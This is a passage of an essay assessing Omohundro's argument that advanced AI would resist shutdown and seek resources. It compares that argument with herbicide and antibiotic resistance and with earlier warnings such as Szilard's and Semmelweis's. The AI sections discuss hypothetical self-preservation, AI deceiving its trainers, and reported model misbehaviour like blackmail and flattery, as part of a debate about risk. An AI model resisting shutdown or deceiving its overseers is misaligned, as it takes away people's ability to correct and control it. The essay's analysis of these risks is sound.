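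The smooth progress of neural networks therefore doesn't refute Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources. An AI could have both drives whether it became capable in an afternoon or over 15 years. Omohundro's argument shouldn't lose credit because Yudkowsky misjudged the route to human-level AI.

The result does weaken one step in Omohundro's derivation. He relied on self-improvement to turn systems of every kind into something close to a utility maximizer, but the AI systems of 2026 got their abilities mainly from training by people. If they have consistent goals, those goals probably came from training, and Omohundro's reason for expecting such goals from any design doesn't apply.

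The argument about drives ruled out, at most, an advanced AI that let people switch it off even though it could easily have stopped them and nobody had taken steps to counteract the drives. In 2008 no one could build a machine advanced enough to test this. By the time companies could, they were training their products to follow instructions and accept correction, so good behaviour by commercial models is weak evidence against the drives.

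An exception like this is acceptable if people can check it separately. By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory implied. Some suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Astronomers later tried the same explanation for Mercury's odd orbit and named the missing planet Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and explaining the orbit took a new theory of gravity. A similar check for AI would be to train similar models with and without the safety measures and compare them. If the models without the measures resisted being switched off no more than the others did, the exception would have failed.

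### Whether a deep theory owes advance predictions

In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early work had relied too much on a powerful concept, recursive self-improvement, and given too little weight to how messy such concepts become when applied to the real world. He suspected that Yudkowsky was making the same mistake with consequentialism, by which they meant choosing actions for their expected outcomes.

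Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but explained it differently. He had concentrated on the most interesting way AI could become powerful, because it was his best answer to Hanson. Meanwhile, AI became powerful in a more boring way, when companies ran learning programs on thousands of specialized chips. He compared this to a start-up that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers. The founders' ideas about serving a million users may have been good, but they never got the chance to use them.

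Yudkowsky distinguished between getting an argument wrong and making a sound argument about the wrong subject, and said that people should learn different lessons from each. An engineer who miscalculates how much weight a bridge can carry needs better engineering, while one who gets the weight right but doesn't notice that the river is about to change course needs to consider more things. He put his own error in the second group.

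Ngo rightly replied that anyone who uses a correct argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant. If that assumption is false, the forecast is wrong, however good the rest of the reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such assumptions aloud. Ngo then said that anyone told in 2008 to expect a surprising revolution in AI should have become less confident that self-improvement would matter most, even without knowing what the revolution would be.

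Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he had always meant self-improvement as a way for an already capable AI to go much further, not as the way AI would reach human-level generality. The 2008 list supports this only in part. In what he then called the major nightmare, an AI starts less capable than its programmers and improves itself to the level of a very smart human. He thought researchers were less likely to bring AI to that level themselves. His later account makes his earlier position look closer to what happened than it was.

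Ngo then asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions from expected utility theory, the theory behind the warnings, saying he would expect a deep theory of intelligent agents to have some. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions were so basic that people already knew them. For example, the theory implies that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. That does follow from the theory, but a skeptic will dismiss it as common sense.

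Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory, but he worried that clever people have often convinced themselves that an elegant theory explained the existing data much better than it did. Science guards against this by making people commit to predictions before they see the result. Yudkowsky answered that there were only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that both had already happened. He argued that someone who refuses to reason from them will still make forecasts about AI, but will base those forecasts on unexamined theories.

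In principle, a fact supports a theory to the extent that it is more probable if the theory is true than if it is false, whether it was discovered before or after the theory. In practice, the order matters because people who already know the fact can adjust their reasoning until the theory predicts it, often without noticing. Advance predictions therefore matter most when a theory is flexible, and a theory under which almost any pattern of choices maximizes something is about as flexible as possible.

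Predictions of this kind were also easier to find than the two of them suggested. One reader of the exchange proposed a test on bacteria. Many bacteria can turn one nutrient into another and back again, but running both reactions at once wastes energy. If bacteria use resources efficiently, we should be able to assign each nutrient a value such that the cell holds back any reaction that turns a more valuable nutrient into a less valuable one. A biologist could check this in a cell that nobody had yet tested for it. A success would support the general theory more than its application to AI, because bacteria are shaped by evolution.

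Yudkowsky made one advance prediction about AI. He said that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many new kinds of problem, it will by default give weights to outcomes and to the possible paths towards them. It will then roughly multiply these weights to divide its resources among competing plans. Researchers could in principle look for this inside a trained model. But he qualified the prediction with "by default", "usually" and "roughly", and he didn't say what researchers would see if the prediction were false.

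Yudkowsky insisted that he wasn't treating his theory like thermodynamics. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should try to work out which way is north but shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map. This is sensible advice, but he didn't obviously follow it, since he gave a confident answer when Ngo asked for the chance that some unexpected good development would save humanity. He put it below 10%, partly because he thought people were too unprepared to make use of one.

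### The charge that nothing could refute it

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have strange goals and kill everyone in pursuing them. Some reviewers who were already worried about AI, including Zvi Mowshowitz, recommended the book to general readers but disagreed with parts of it.

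Clara Collier was less impressed, although she too takes the danger of superintelligence seriously. In *More Was Possible*, she pointed out that the technology had changed completely since 2008 while the conclusions had stayed the same. In 2006, she wrote, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design AI by hand, and expected its values to change drastically as it improved itself. In 2025 he and Soares argued that AI would have alien values because developers grow it through training instead of designing it. She described their thesis as "selectively permeable to evidence", because they used facts about current AI when these supported their case and otherwise turned to pure theory.

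A design-independent argument is supposed to survive a change of technology, so the unchanged conclusion isn't suspicious in itself. Collier's stronger point is about using training as evidence. Learning that AI is grown can raise the estimated risk only to the extent that learning it is designed would have lowered it. Suppose someone thinks the two are equally likely, and puts the chance of disaster at 70% before finding out which it will be. If learning that AI is grown raises the chance to 80%, then learning that it is designed would have had to lower it to 60%, because the average must stay at 70%. Yudkowsky can hold that both are very dangerous, but then the switch to training adds little to his case.

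Two months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the harshest version of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded and run Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate work, and they begin by saying that critics expect their work to destroy the world. Their financial interest in the book being wrong is a good reason to check their reasoning carefully, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

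They asked for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of the superintelligence itself. They argued that a theory that applies only to future superintelligence is unfalsifiable in practice. They accused Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to predict either language models or how easily developers would make them behave in a friendly way, and then claiming that their theory had been compatible with these facts all along.

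The book argued that friendly behaviour tells us little about an AI's motives, because training rewards it for appearing friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, they said, but without specific evidence we rightly assume that the coworker is generous. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we trust coworkers partly from long experience that few people are poisoners, and we have no similar record for machines much more capable than we are.

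Their essay calls the theory unfalsifiable but also tries to refute it with evidence. It says the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AIs to plot against people, which users rarely if ever see. If the theory does imply this, it is testable and has done badly on the test. The essay also argues that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and flattery, looks human rather than alien. Its best argument is that Yudkowsky and Soares decide what counts as evidence after seeing it, which would be a fault in how they use the theory rather than in the theory itself.

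Yudkowsky published a list of futures he ruled out in 2008, so it is too strong to claim that his side never makes clear predictions in advance. The criticism is much fairer when applied to what he and others wrote about motives. Barnett and colleagues should also say what would change their minds. They expect developers to make AI safe by finding and fixing faults, as engineers did with cars and planes. Anyone with this view can treat every bad incident as one more fault to fix, unless they say beforehand how many incidents, or what kind, would show that the fixes weren't working.

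One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, objected that some warnings have to rest on logic, because dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be very easy to prevent, until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI could presumably think of it too. This is a good reason to take precautions without waiting for an example. But anyone who relies on this argument can't treat good behaviour by today's models as irrelevant while counting their bad behaviour as confirmation.

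The other objection was that the dispute over alien motives is beside the point. Human preferences overlap only in part, so a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish wishes could also be a disaster for everyone else. If that is right, Barnett and colleagues gain very little by showing that AI misbehaves in human ways. People can also check this version of the warning now, since history has many examples of rulers with ordinary human motives whom nobody could remove.

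## Compare it with arguments that pests and microbes will become resistant

Biologists have long predicted that a weed or microbe will become resistant if people keep using one poison on it, often before anyone knows how it will happen. These predictions have the same form as Omohundro's. Natural selection is also an optimization process, as Yudkowsky pointed out, so this is the closest parallel that an observer in 2008 could have studied. Weeds became resistant to the herbicide glyphosate after experts had explained why they probably wouldn't, but the bacterium that causes strep throat still hasn't become resistant to penicillin after about 80 years.

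### The selection argument

Suppose a farmer sprays a field every spring with a herbicide that kills 99% of ordinary weeds. One weed in a billion has an inherited change that lets it survive. Each spraying makes resistant plants 100 times more common relative to ordinary ones. If the survivors' seeds refill the field each year, after four sprayings there is one resistant plant for every ten ordinary ones, and after the fifth there are ten resistant plants for every ordinary one.

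This calculation does not depend on how the plant survives, whether by a waxier leaf or a different enzyme. The argument assumes only that plants differ in how well they survive the spray, that they pass the difference on to their seeds, and that the farmer keeps spraying. Omohundro's argument similarly does not specify how a machine would stop people from switching it off.

The timing of resistance depends on the details. If one weed in a billion has the change, a field of ten million weeds has about a 1% chance of containing even one, so resistance might take many years to appear. If the change also halves the number of seeds a plant produces, the ratio of resistant to ordinary plants rises 50-fold in a year with spraying and halves in a year without it. A change that makes the plant sterile will never spread, however often the farmer sprays.

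### Why Monsanto expected no resistant weeds

Monsanto began selling glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, in 1974. It kills plants by blocking an enzyme called EPSPS, which they need to make three amino acids. Weeds resistant to other herbicides had started to appear in the 1960s, according to CropLife's *Restocking the Herbicides Toolbox*, but after two decades of glyphosate use nobody had confirmed a weed that had evolved resistance to it.

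In 1993 Monsanto asked the US Department of Agriculture to approve soybeans that it had engineered to survive the herbicide glyphosate. Farmers could then spray whole fields during the growing season, exposing far more weeds to the herbicide. NPR's *Why Monsanto Thought Weeds Would Never Defeat Roundup* reports that the company discussed resistant weeds in two short paragraphs and described glyphosate as having "low risk for weed resistance".

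Four Monsanto scientists gave the reasons at length in *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* (Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues, 1997). They noted that few plant species are naturally resistant and that glyphosate doesn't stay active in the soil. Researchers had tried to produce resistant crops by exposing plants and cell cultures to the herbicide, sometimes after causing mutations in them, with only limited success. Glyphosate also binds to the enzyme EPSPS in the same place as one of the enzyme's raw materials, so a change that kept the herbicide out might leave the plant less able to survive.

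*Thirty years of glyphosate‐resistant crops and weeds* (Alcántara‐de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that about one in 20 million copies of the EPSPS gene would be resistant to glyphosate. Monsanto assumed that strong resistance would take several changes to the enzyme at once, and thought the chance of that was almost infinitely small. In a laboratory test on thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study, mutations never produced resistance to glyphosate, but they produced resistance to two other herbicides at a rate of about one in 31,000.

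Monsanto's scientists had spent more than a decade and many millions of dollars making crops that could survive glyphosate, and one of them called the work the company's "Manhattan Project". The difficulty of that work gave them another reason to think weeds were unlikely to develop resistance by chance.

Jonathan Gressel, a plant geneticist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, disagreed. Green Left's *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup* (1997) describes a review in which he pointed out that some crop plants already varied in how well they tolerated glyphosate, so weeds probably did too. If all the weeds of a species come up together, a single spraying selects among the whole year's plants, so it didn't matter much that glyphosate soon stops working in the soil. Many weeds had become resistant to paraquat, a herbicide that lasts an even shorter time in the environment.

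In *Genetic Engineering Can Either Exacerbate or Alleviate Herbicide Resistance*, Gressel (1997) applied the selection argument case by case and criticized sweeping claims about the dangers of "superweeds". He argued that engineering crops to survive a little-used herbicide could slow resistance, because farmers would rely less on the overused ones. He expected the opposite from crops like Monsanto's, which were engineered to survive a popular herbicide that attacks a single target in the plant.

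### How the weeds survived

Researchers in Australia reported the first glyphosate-resistant weed, rigid ryegrass, in 1996, the same year American farmers planted the first glyphosate-resistant soybeans. The ryegrass grew in a field that had received glyphosate 10 times in 15 years. Bradshaw and colleagues still wrote that there were no verified cases of resistance under field conditions, although their reference list includes the Australian report.

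Other species followed within a few years. In *Occurrence and Mechanisms of Weed Resistance to Glyphosate*, Stoltenberg and Jeschke describe resistant goosegrass in Malaysia and resistant horseweed in Delaware, where some farmers had used nothing but glyphosate on their soybeans for only three years. NPR counted 20 resistant species in 2012, and *Overview of glyphosate-resistant weeds worldwide* (2017) counted 38. By September 2025 there were at least 62, according to Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues. New resistant species have appeared more slowly since 2020, probably because most of the weeds that could become resistant already have.

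The Malaysian goosegrass had an altered EPSPS enzyme, which Bradshaw and colleagues had thought unlikely to help a weed. A single change made the plants only two to three times as resistant as ordinary ones, but this can be enough to survive, especially where spraying is uneven. Further changes can then build on the first. In one species of pigweed, it took 3.8 units of glyphosate to halve the normal enzyme's activity, 97 for a version with one change, 3,500 for one with two, and 6,500 for one with three.

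Weed scientists call this gradual build-up creeping resistance, and it explains why Monsanto's estimate was so far off. Suppose each of two changes occurs in one seed in a billion. Only about one seed in a billion billion would have both by chance. But if the first change helps a little, plants that have it will spread, and once they have produced a billion seeds, about one of those seeds should have the second change too.

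Weeds also found ways to survive that leave the enzyme alone:

- Resistant horseweed moves up to 85% of the glyphosate into storage compartments in its cells within four hours, compared with 15% in ordinary plants.
- Some jungle rice has a protein that pumps glyphosate back out of its cells.
- Palmer amaranth can carry more than 100 extra copies of the EPSPS gene, and makes so much of the enzyme that the herbicide can't block it all.
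- The sprayed leaves of some giant ragweed die within hours, before much glyphosate can spread from them, and the plant then regrows from its buds.

Giant ragweed was a surprise, because glyphosate normally kills slowly. Monsanto had less reason to be surprised by the extra gene copies. No weed had been known to resist a herbicide this way, but researchers had already seen it in carrot cells grown with glyphosate, in a 1992 study that Bradshaw and colleagues cited. Most plants can break glyphosate down to some extent, so many people would have expected weeds to become resistant by doing this faster. Few have, and Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues find that puzzling.

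Monsanto's scientists were right about some of the biology. The pigweed enzyme with three changes is about 70% less efficient than the normal one, and plants that have it produce fewer flower heads when they compete with ordinary plants without glyphosate. Resistance took 22 years to appear, and it has evolved fairly slowly for a herbicide used on such a large area. These facts supported a forecast of slow resistance, but the company took them as reason to expect almost none.

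The scale of farming made this mistake worse. If a hectare has a million weeds and one in 20 million is resistant, there is one resistant weed in every 20 hectares. In 1996 farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of glyphosate-resistant crops, which at that rate would contain 85,000 resistant weeds. By 2014 they were planting 179 million hectares, which would contain about nine million.

### A bacterium that penicillin still kills

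Group A streptococcus causes strep throat and some much more dangerous infections. Doctors have treated it with penicillin since the 1940s, and it infects about 700 million people a year, so the selection argument seems to apply to it as strongly as to any weed. Yet *Identification of Streptococcus pyogenes isolates with reduced beta-lactam susceptibility* (Amusin, Simons and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of clinical resistance to penicillin or related drugs.

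Other bacteria became resistant to penicillin long ago, and group A strep has become resistant to other drugs. *Antibiotic Treatment, Mechanisms for Failure, and Adjunctive Therapies for Infections* (Johnson and LaRock, 2021) reports that doctors found penicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* in 1942, a year after the drug's first clinical trials. It also reports that clindamycin resistance among group A strep in the United States rose from about 0.5% in 2003 to as much as 15% in children. Group A strep can clearly evolve resistance, so the reason it hasn't become resistant to penicillin must have something to do with that drug in particular.

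Penicillin does sometimes fail to cure strep throat. The bacteria can hide inside human cells, which penicillin can't enter, and other microbes in the throat can destroy the drug before it reaches them. Counting these failures as resistance would make the selection argument's prediction much weaker, because it would then cover any way of surviving treatment. A bacterium that survives because another microbe destroyed the drug also has no inherited advantage to pass on.

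In October 1996, specialists met at Rockefeller University in New York to discuss why penicillin still worked against group A strep. *Why Have Group A Streptococci Remained Susceptible to Penicillin?* (Horn, Zabriskie and colleagues, 1998) summarized their explanations. Some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, but group A strep might be unable to make it, or the enzyme might be toxic to it. Penicillin works by binding to proteins that build the cell wall, and group A strep might not survive with versions of these proteins that bind penicillin weakly. It might also be bad at acquiring genes from other bacteria, or the conditions for resistance might not have arisen yet.

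The specialists did not conclude that penicillin was safe. They pointed out that people could once have said the same about pneumococcus, a related bacterium that had since become resistant.

Later work supports the idea that changes to the cell-wall proteins harm group A strep too much. Hayes, Lacey and colleagues (2020), in *Restricted Sequence Variation in Streptococcus pyogenes Penicillin Binding Proteins*, compared the genomes of 9,667 group A strep samples and 2,520 pneumococcus samples. They found changes in the part of one of these proteins where penicillin binds in 25.3% of the pneumococcus samples but only 0.04% of the group A strep samples. Researchers have produced less susceptible group A strep in the laboratory, but those bacteria grow slowly, and some can no longer cause disease.

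There are now some signs of change. In 2019 researchers described two related samples from Washington State. Stopping their growth took eight times the usual concentration of ampicillin, a close relative of penicillin. CIDRAP's *Mutated Strep strains found with lower antibiotic susceptibility* reported on a 2020 study that found mutations in one of the cell-wall proteins in 137 of 7,025 strains. The mutated strains were less susceptible than others but not resistant, and they could spread from person to person. James Musser, who led the study, warned that strep's susceptibility to these antibiotics may soon end.

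The matter was still unsettled in 2026. Amusin and colleagues tested bacteria from 902 American children with sore throats and found variants linked to lower susceptibility in 25. Stopping the variants they tested took about 1.5 to 2 times as much penicillin as stopping ordinary strains, but none reached the level that counts as resistant. Beres, Zhu and colleagues had found much the same in *Integrative Reverse Genetic Analysis Identifies Polymorphisms Contributing to Decreased Antimicrobial Agent Susceptibility* (2022), when they made single changes to the protein and each roughly doubled the amount of penicillin needed.

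Penicillin resistance has appeared in the bacterium's closest relative, which is a worrying precedent. Xie, Tan and colleagues describe a man who had taken penicillin for three years to prevent skin infections (*Penicillin-resistant Streptococcus dysgalactiae subsp. equisimilis and the association with penicillin-binding protein mutations*, 2026). Stopping the bacteria found in his blood took at least 64 times the usual concentration of penicillin, and they had 11 changes in a single cell-wall protein. Such cases are still very rare, but they show that prolonged treatment can select for resistance even in a species that penicillin almost always kills.

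### What separated the two cases

Both glyphosate and penicillin put strong pressure on very large populations, so the amount of killing doesn't explain the different results. Pneumococcus is a helpful comparison for group A strep because it faces the same drug and has similar cell-wall proteins.

One difference is the supply of useful variation. Weeds already varied in their tolerance of glyphosate, and Bradshaw and colleagues even cited two studies from the 1980s on inherited differences in susceptibility in field bindweed, a common weed. Pneumococcus can pick up pieces of resistant genes from related bacteria. Group A strep seems to do this less easily, but Beres and colleagues found a sample from New Zealand in which an entire cell-wall gene had come from another species.

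It also matters how much resistance harms the organism. Some weeds suffer little from it, and Palmer amaranth with many extra gene copies shows no obvious disadvantage in the field. In *Compensatory Evolution of pbp Mutations Restores the Fitness Cost*, Albarracín Orio, Piñas and colleagues (2011) found that one resistance mutation harmed pneumococcus but that further mutations fully made up for the harm. Nobody has found group A strep that is fully resistant and has also made up for the harm.

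Weeds also have more ways to become resistant than group A strep does. Glyphosate has to enter a leaf, travel through the plant and reach one enzyme, and a weed can interfere at almost any point. Several weak defences can add up to a strong one. For group A strep, researchers mainly discuss two possibilities, destroying penicillin or changing the proteins it binds to, and both seem difficult.

Finally, the two predictions differ in scope. The warning about glyphosate came true as soon as any weed became resistant. If 300 species each had an independent 1% chance of becoming resistant, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would. The prediction that some bacterium would resist penicillin also came true almost at once, but predicting that group A strep in particular will become resistant is much riskier. Similarly, it is riskier to claim that a given advanced AI will resist being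 switched off than to claim that some advanced AI will.

An observer in 1997 would still have found it hard to tell the weed and strep cases apart. Bradshaw and colleagues gave reasons similar to those of the specialists in New York, including that changes to the chemical's target would harm the organism. Those reasons proved misleading for weeds but have held up well for group A strep. The best clue was how many routes to resistance each argument left open. Monsanto's scientists had good evidence against one route, a large change to EPSPS in a single step, but to show that resistance was unlikely they had to rule out every route, while Gressel needed only one to work.

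So the glyphosate case doesn't show that people should ignore mechanisms. Gressel drew on facts about variation in crops and the timing of germination. The general argument alone would have led to the same prediction for ryegrass and strep. People could distinguish the two cases only by knowing the mechanisms, although partial knowledge made Monsanto overconfident.

### A direction without a date

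The time resistance took to appear varied widely. The dates below come from Beres and colleagues, Johnson and LaRock, and Alcántara‐de la Cruz and colleagues.

| Organism and chemical | First use | First resistance | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Staphylococcus aureus* and penicillin | 1941 | 1942 | 1 year |
| Weeds and glyphosate | 1974 | 1996 | 22 years |
| Pneumococcus and penicillin | Early 1940s | Mid-1960s | 25 years |
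| Group B strep and penicillin | Early 1940s | Mid-1990s | 50 years |
| *Streptococcus dysgalactiae* and penicillin | Early 1940s | 2010 | 70 years |
| Group A strep and penicillin | Early 1940s | None confirmed by May 2026 | More than 80 years |

The selection argument gives the same forecast for every row, that resistance will become more common if it can. This was useful even without a date, because it gave farmers a reason to rotate herbicides and doctors a reason to keep testing bacteria, both small burdens compared with losing glyphosate or penicillin. But a company couldn't use it to predict whether its product would keep working for two years or 50.

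The forecast also depends on what people do. In *My view*, Powles (2003) drew on 20 years of work on resistant weeds in Australia to argue that glyphosate resistance was a real risk but "not inevitable". He thought it had been slow to appear because resistance genes were rare and farmers had varied their crops and methods, and he urged them to keep doing so. This resembles Omohundro's exception for drives that designers counteract, but Powles could name the countermeasures, and farmers could compare fields with and without them.

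Omohundro's argument also predicts a tendency but not when it will appear. An observer who accepted it in 2008 had reason to watch for self-protection in planning machines, but couldn't tell whether it would appear in the first such machine or the thousandth. Nor could the observer assume that what holds back a bacterium would hold back a machine. Selection acts only on present effects, so a change that does harm now will usually die out even if it would have been valuable later, but a machine that plans ahead could accept a loss now for a later gain.

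The most important difference is the selection argument's track record. When Bradshaw and colleagues wrote, weeds had already become resistant to atrazine, paraquat and several other herbicides, and bacteria had been developing resistance to antibiotics for half a century. Gressel was applying a tested idea to one more chemical, so he easily met Hanson's demand that people try a concept on nearby cases first. Anyone can now also work out how often the idea has been right. Heap (2026), in *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database*, lists 31 ways herbicides attack plants, and weeds have become resistant to 21 of them. Nobody in 2008 could have worked out a similar figure for AI drives, because nobody had built a machine of the kind Omohundro described.

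## Compare it with other warnings given before a mechanism was known

AI drives had no track record in 2008, but an observer deciding how far to trust the argument could have looked at other fields where people had warned of a danger before anyone knew how the harm would come about. It is easy to choose only cases that fit one's existing view. Someone who worries about AI will think of Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb, while someone who doesn't will think of Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who lost a bet about the world running short of metals.

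### How to choose the cases

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Katja Grace's study of Szilard in 2015. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), people had already cited Szilard as someone who predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and acted to reduce the risk, and MIRI wanted to know whether the story was true. The story was worth checking, but a warning remembered because it was right can't show how often such warnings are right.

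In *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts looked for others like Szilard, who had worked on a severe problem at least a decade ahead, without broad scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether their efforts were working. It examined 20 leads in 10 to 20 hours. None was clearly as prescient as Szilard, though six might prove to be examples on closer study. The AI warnings of 2008 would meet most of these conditions, so there are very few known cases to compare them with. The survey also wasn't designed to count people who prepared for dangers that never came.

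Allan Mazur used a fairer method in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. According to the review of his book in *Resources*, he took 31 public controversies over health and technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had published in 1977. Because Mazur hadn't drawn up the list, he couldn't leave out cases that spoiled his conclusion. He deliberately chose old cases because scientists had since changed their minds about many of them. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

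Anyone comparing warnings should set the criteria before looking at how the cases ended, and include every case that meets them, even the failures. They should judge each warning by what its author said at the time, because people can stretch a vague one to fit whatever happened later. It also matters whether the warner began with an observed effect or, as with the AI warnings of 2008, with an argument alone. A doctor who notices that patients in one ward die more often has a real pattern to explain, even if the first explanation is wrong. Someone who only reasons that a disaster must be possible has no such pattern, and one bad step can invalidate the whole argument.

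The four warnings below differ in whether they rested on argument or observation and in whether they proved right, with one case for each combination. This selection guarantees that half of them proved right, so they can show how such warnings succeed and fail but not how often.

### Szilard looks for an element

In September 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read in a London newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed industrial atomic power as moonshine. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls thinking this over as he walked around the city. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. While crossing a street, he realized that an element that gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction.

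If the number of neutrons doubles at each step, one neutron becomes about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> after 80 steps, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If each neutron produces only 0.9 of a neutron on average, 1,000 of them die out within 80 steps. Some neutrons also escape through the surface, so the reaction needs a large enough lump of material.

Szilard's argument was conditional, like the best version of the AI risk argument. If a suitable element existed, enough of it would sustain a chain reaction. He began applying for patents in March 1934 without knowing whether such an element existed. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he assigned the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

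Unlike Omohundro, Szilard could list the candidates, because there were 92 known elements. He suspected beryllium first. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to break into two other particles and a neutron, and he thought a neutron from outside might trigger this. But the published mass of helium was wrong, as the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered, and beryllium is stable. Szilard then wanted to pay someone to test all the elements in turn, which he thought would cost £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but couldn't.

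Indium also looked promising, since it had more radioactive forms than it should have had. After two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, Szilard found that he could explain the extra forms without supposing that neutrons split indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had just discovered in Berlin that uranium breaks in two when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January. He wrote at the time that it revived "all the hopes and fears" he had had in 1934 and 1935, according to the US government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. On 26 January he sent a telegram to keep the patent in force. He borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn, a physicist at Columbia University, looked for neutrons from uranium and found them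 in one afternoon.

Szilard told this story on tape in about 1960, so he may have made it neater in hindsight, but the patents and letters are dated. Other physicists had good reasons to be unimpressed before 1939. Much of the chain-reaction patent concerns heavier kinds of neutron that physicists had never observed, and the chains it describes would not have worked. His first application named uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking up, but he spent his time on beryllium and indium.

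He probably gave up too easily, though. Suppose he was initially 50% sure that exactly one element would work, and thought each of the 92 equally likely to be it. Ruling out two of them should have lowered his confidence only to about 49%. A bigger drop made sense only if beryllium and indium had been much better candidates than the rest. The argument had been sound all along, but he could find out whether any element met its condition only by testing them.

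Even after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia, called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it might kill you. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing the possibility down, but Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions, so they could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about what to do.

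### Semmelweis and the two divisions

Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, based his warning on deaths he could count. In the 1840s he worked at the maternity hospital in Vienna, where many women died of childbed fever soon after giving birth. Medical students trained in one division of the hospital and midwives in the other. In his treatise, translated as *Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1983), Semmelweis explains that the students' division admitted patients four days a week and the midwives' division the other three. A woman's division therefore depended mainly on when she arrived, not on how ill she was. Yet over six years, the death rate in the students' division averaged three times the rate in the midwives'.

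In 1847 a colleague of his died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and the signs of his illness resembled childbed fever. The students went from autopsies to the maternity ward, and the midwives did not. Semmelweis concluded that the students were carrying something from the corpses on their hands, and made them wash in a chlorine solution. Sinclair (1909), in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, gives the deaths in the last full year before the washing began and in the first full year with it:

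| Division | Deaths in 1846 | Deaths in 1848 |
|---|---|---|
| First (medical students) | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) |
| Second (midwives) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

The death rate in the midwives' division also fell by about half, so something else may have improved across the hospital. But if the students' division had improved only by the same proportion, about 194 women would have died there in 1848 instead of 45. The students' division had also had an unusually bad year in 1846, which makes the improvement look larger than it would against an average year.

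The longer record is less dramatic but still supports him. From 1848 to 1859, the death rate was 3.6% in the students' division and 3.1% in the midwives', according to the James Lind Library. Both rates are higher than in 1848 alone, but the large gap between the divisions did not return.

Critics objected that Semmelweis couldn't explain how the matter on a student's hands caused the disease. Carl Levy, an obstetrician in Copenhagen, doubted that enough of it could cling to the fingers to kill anyone. His doubt was reasonable before doctors knew that microbes multiply inside the body. Semmelweis himself blamed decaying animal matter, which was only partly right. A common cause of childbed fever is group A streptococcus, and nobody identified streptococci in these patients until decades later. Semmelweis also hurt his own case by being intolerant of criticism and waiting 13 years to publish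 his treatise.

Semmelweis's critics were still wrong to treat the missing mechanism as a reason for doing nothing. Washing hands was easy, the other division provided a comparison, and the results came within months. But although the AI warnings also lacked a mechanism, Semmelweis is a poor precedent for them, because he was trying to explain hundreds of deaths that had already happened, while Omohundro had no examples of machines resisting being switched off.

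### Power lines and childhood leukaemia

Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper also started from an observed pattern. In 1979 they reported on 344 children and teenagers from Denver who had died of cancer between 1950 and 1973, and 344 living children of the same ages. According to the US National Academies, they classed each home as high-current or low-current by the wiring near it. A home less than 40 metres from thick primary wires, for example, counted as high-current.

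Children who died of cancer had more often lived in high-current homes. According to *Electromagnetic fields and cancer risks* (1992), the risk in such homes was 2.98 times as high for leukaemia (margin of error 1.72 to 5.15) and 2.40 times as high for brain cancer (1.08 to 5.36). Chance alone was therefore unlikely to explain the link with wiring, which two later studies also found.

Wertheimer and Leeper had used the wiring as a stand-in for the magnetic field inside each home, so researchers could test the link by measuring the field more accurately. If the field causes cancer, better measurements should usually strengthen the link, because mistakes about exposure blur a real effect. Suppose a strong field doubles the risk, half of all homes have one, and the wiring misclassifies 30% of homes of each kind. The homes labelled high-current then have an average risk of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 =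 1.7, and the others 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. The study would find a ratio of only about 1.3, and better measurements would raise it towards 2.

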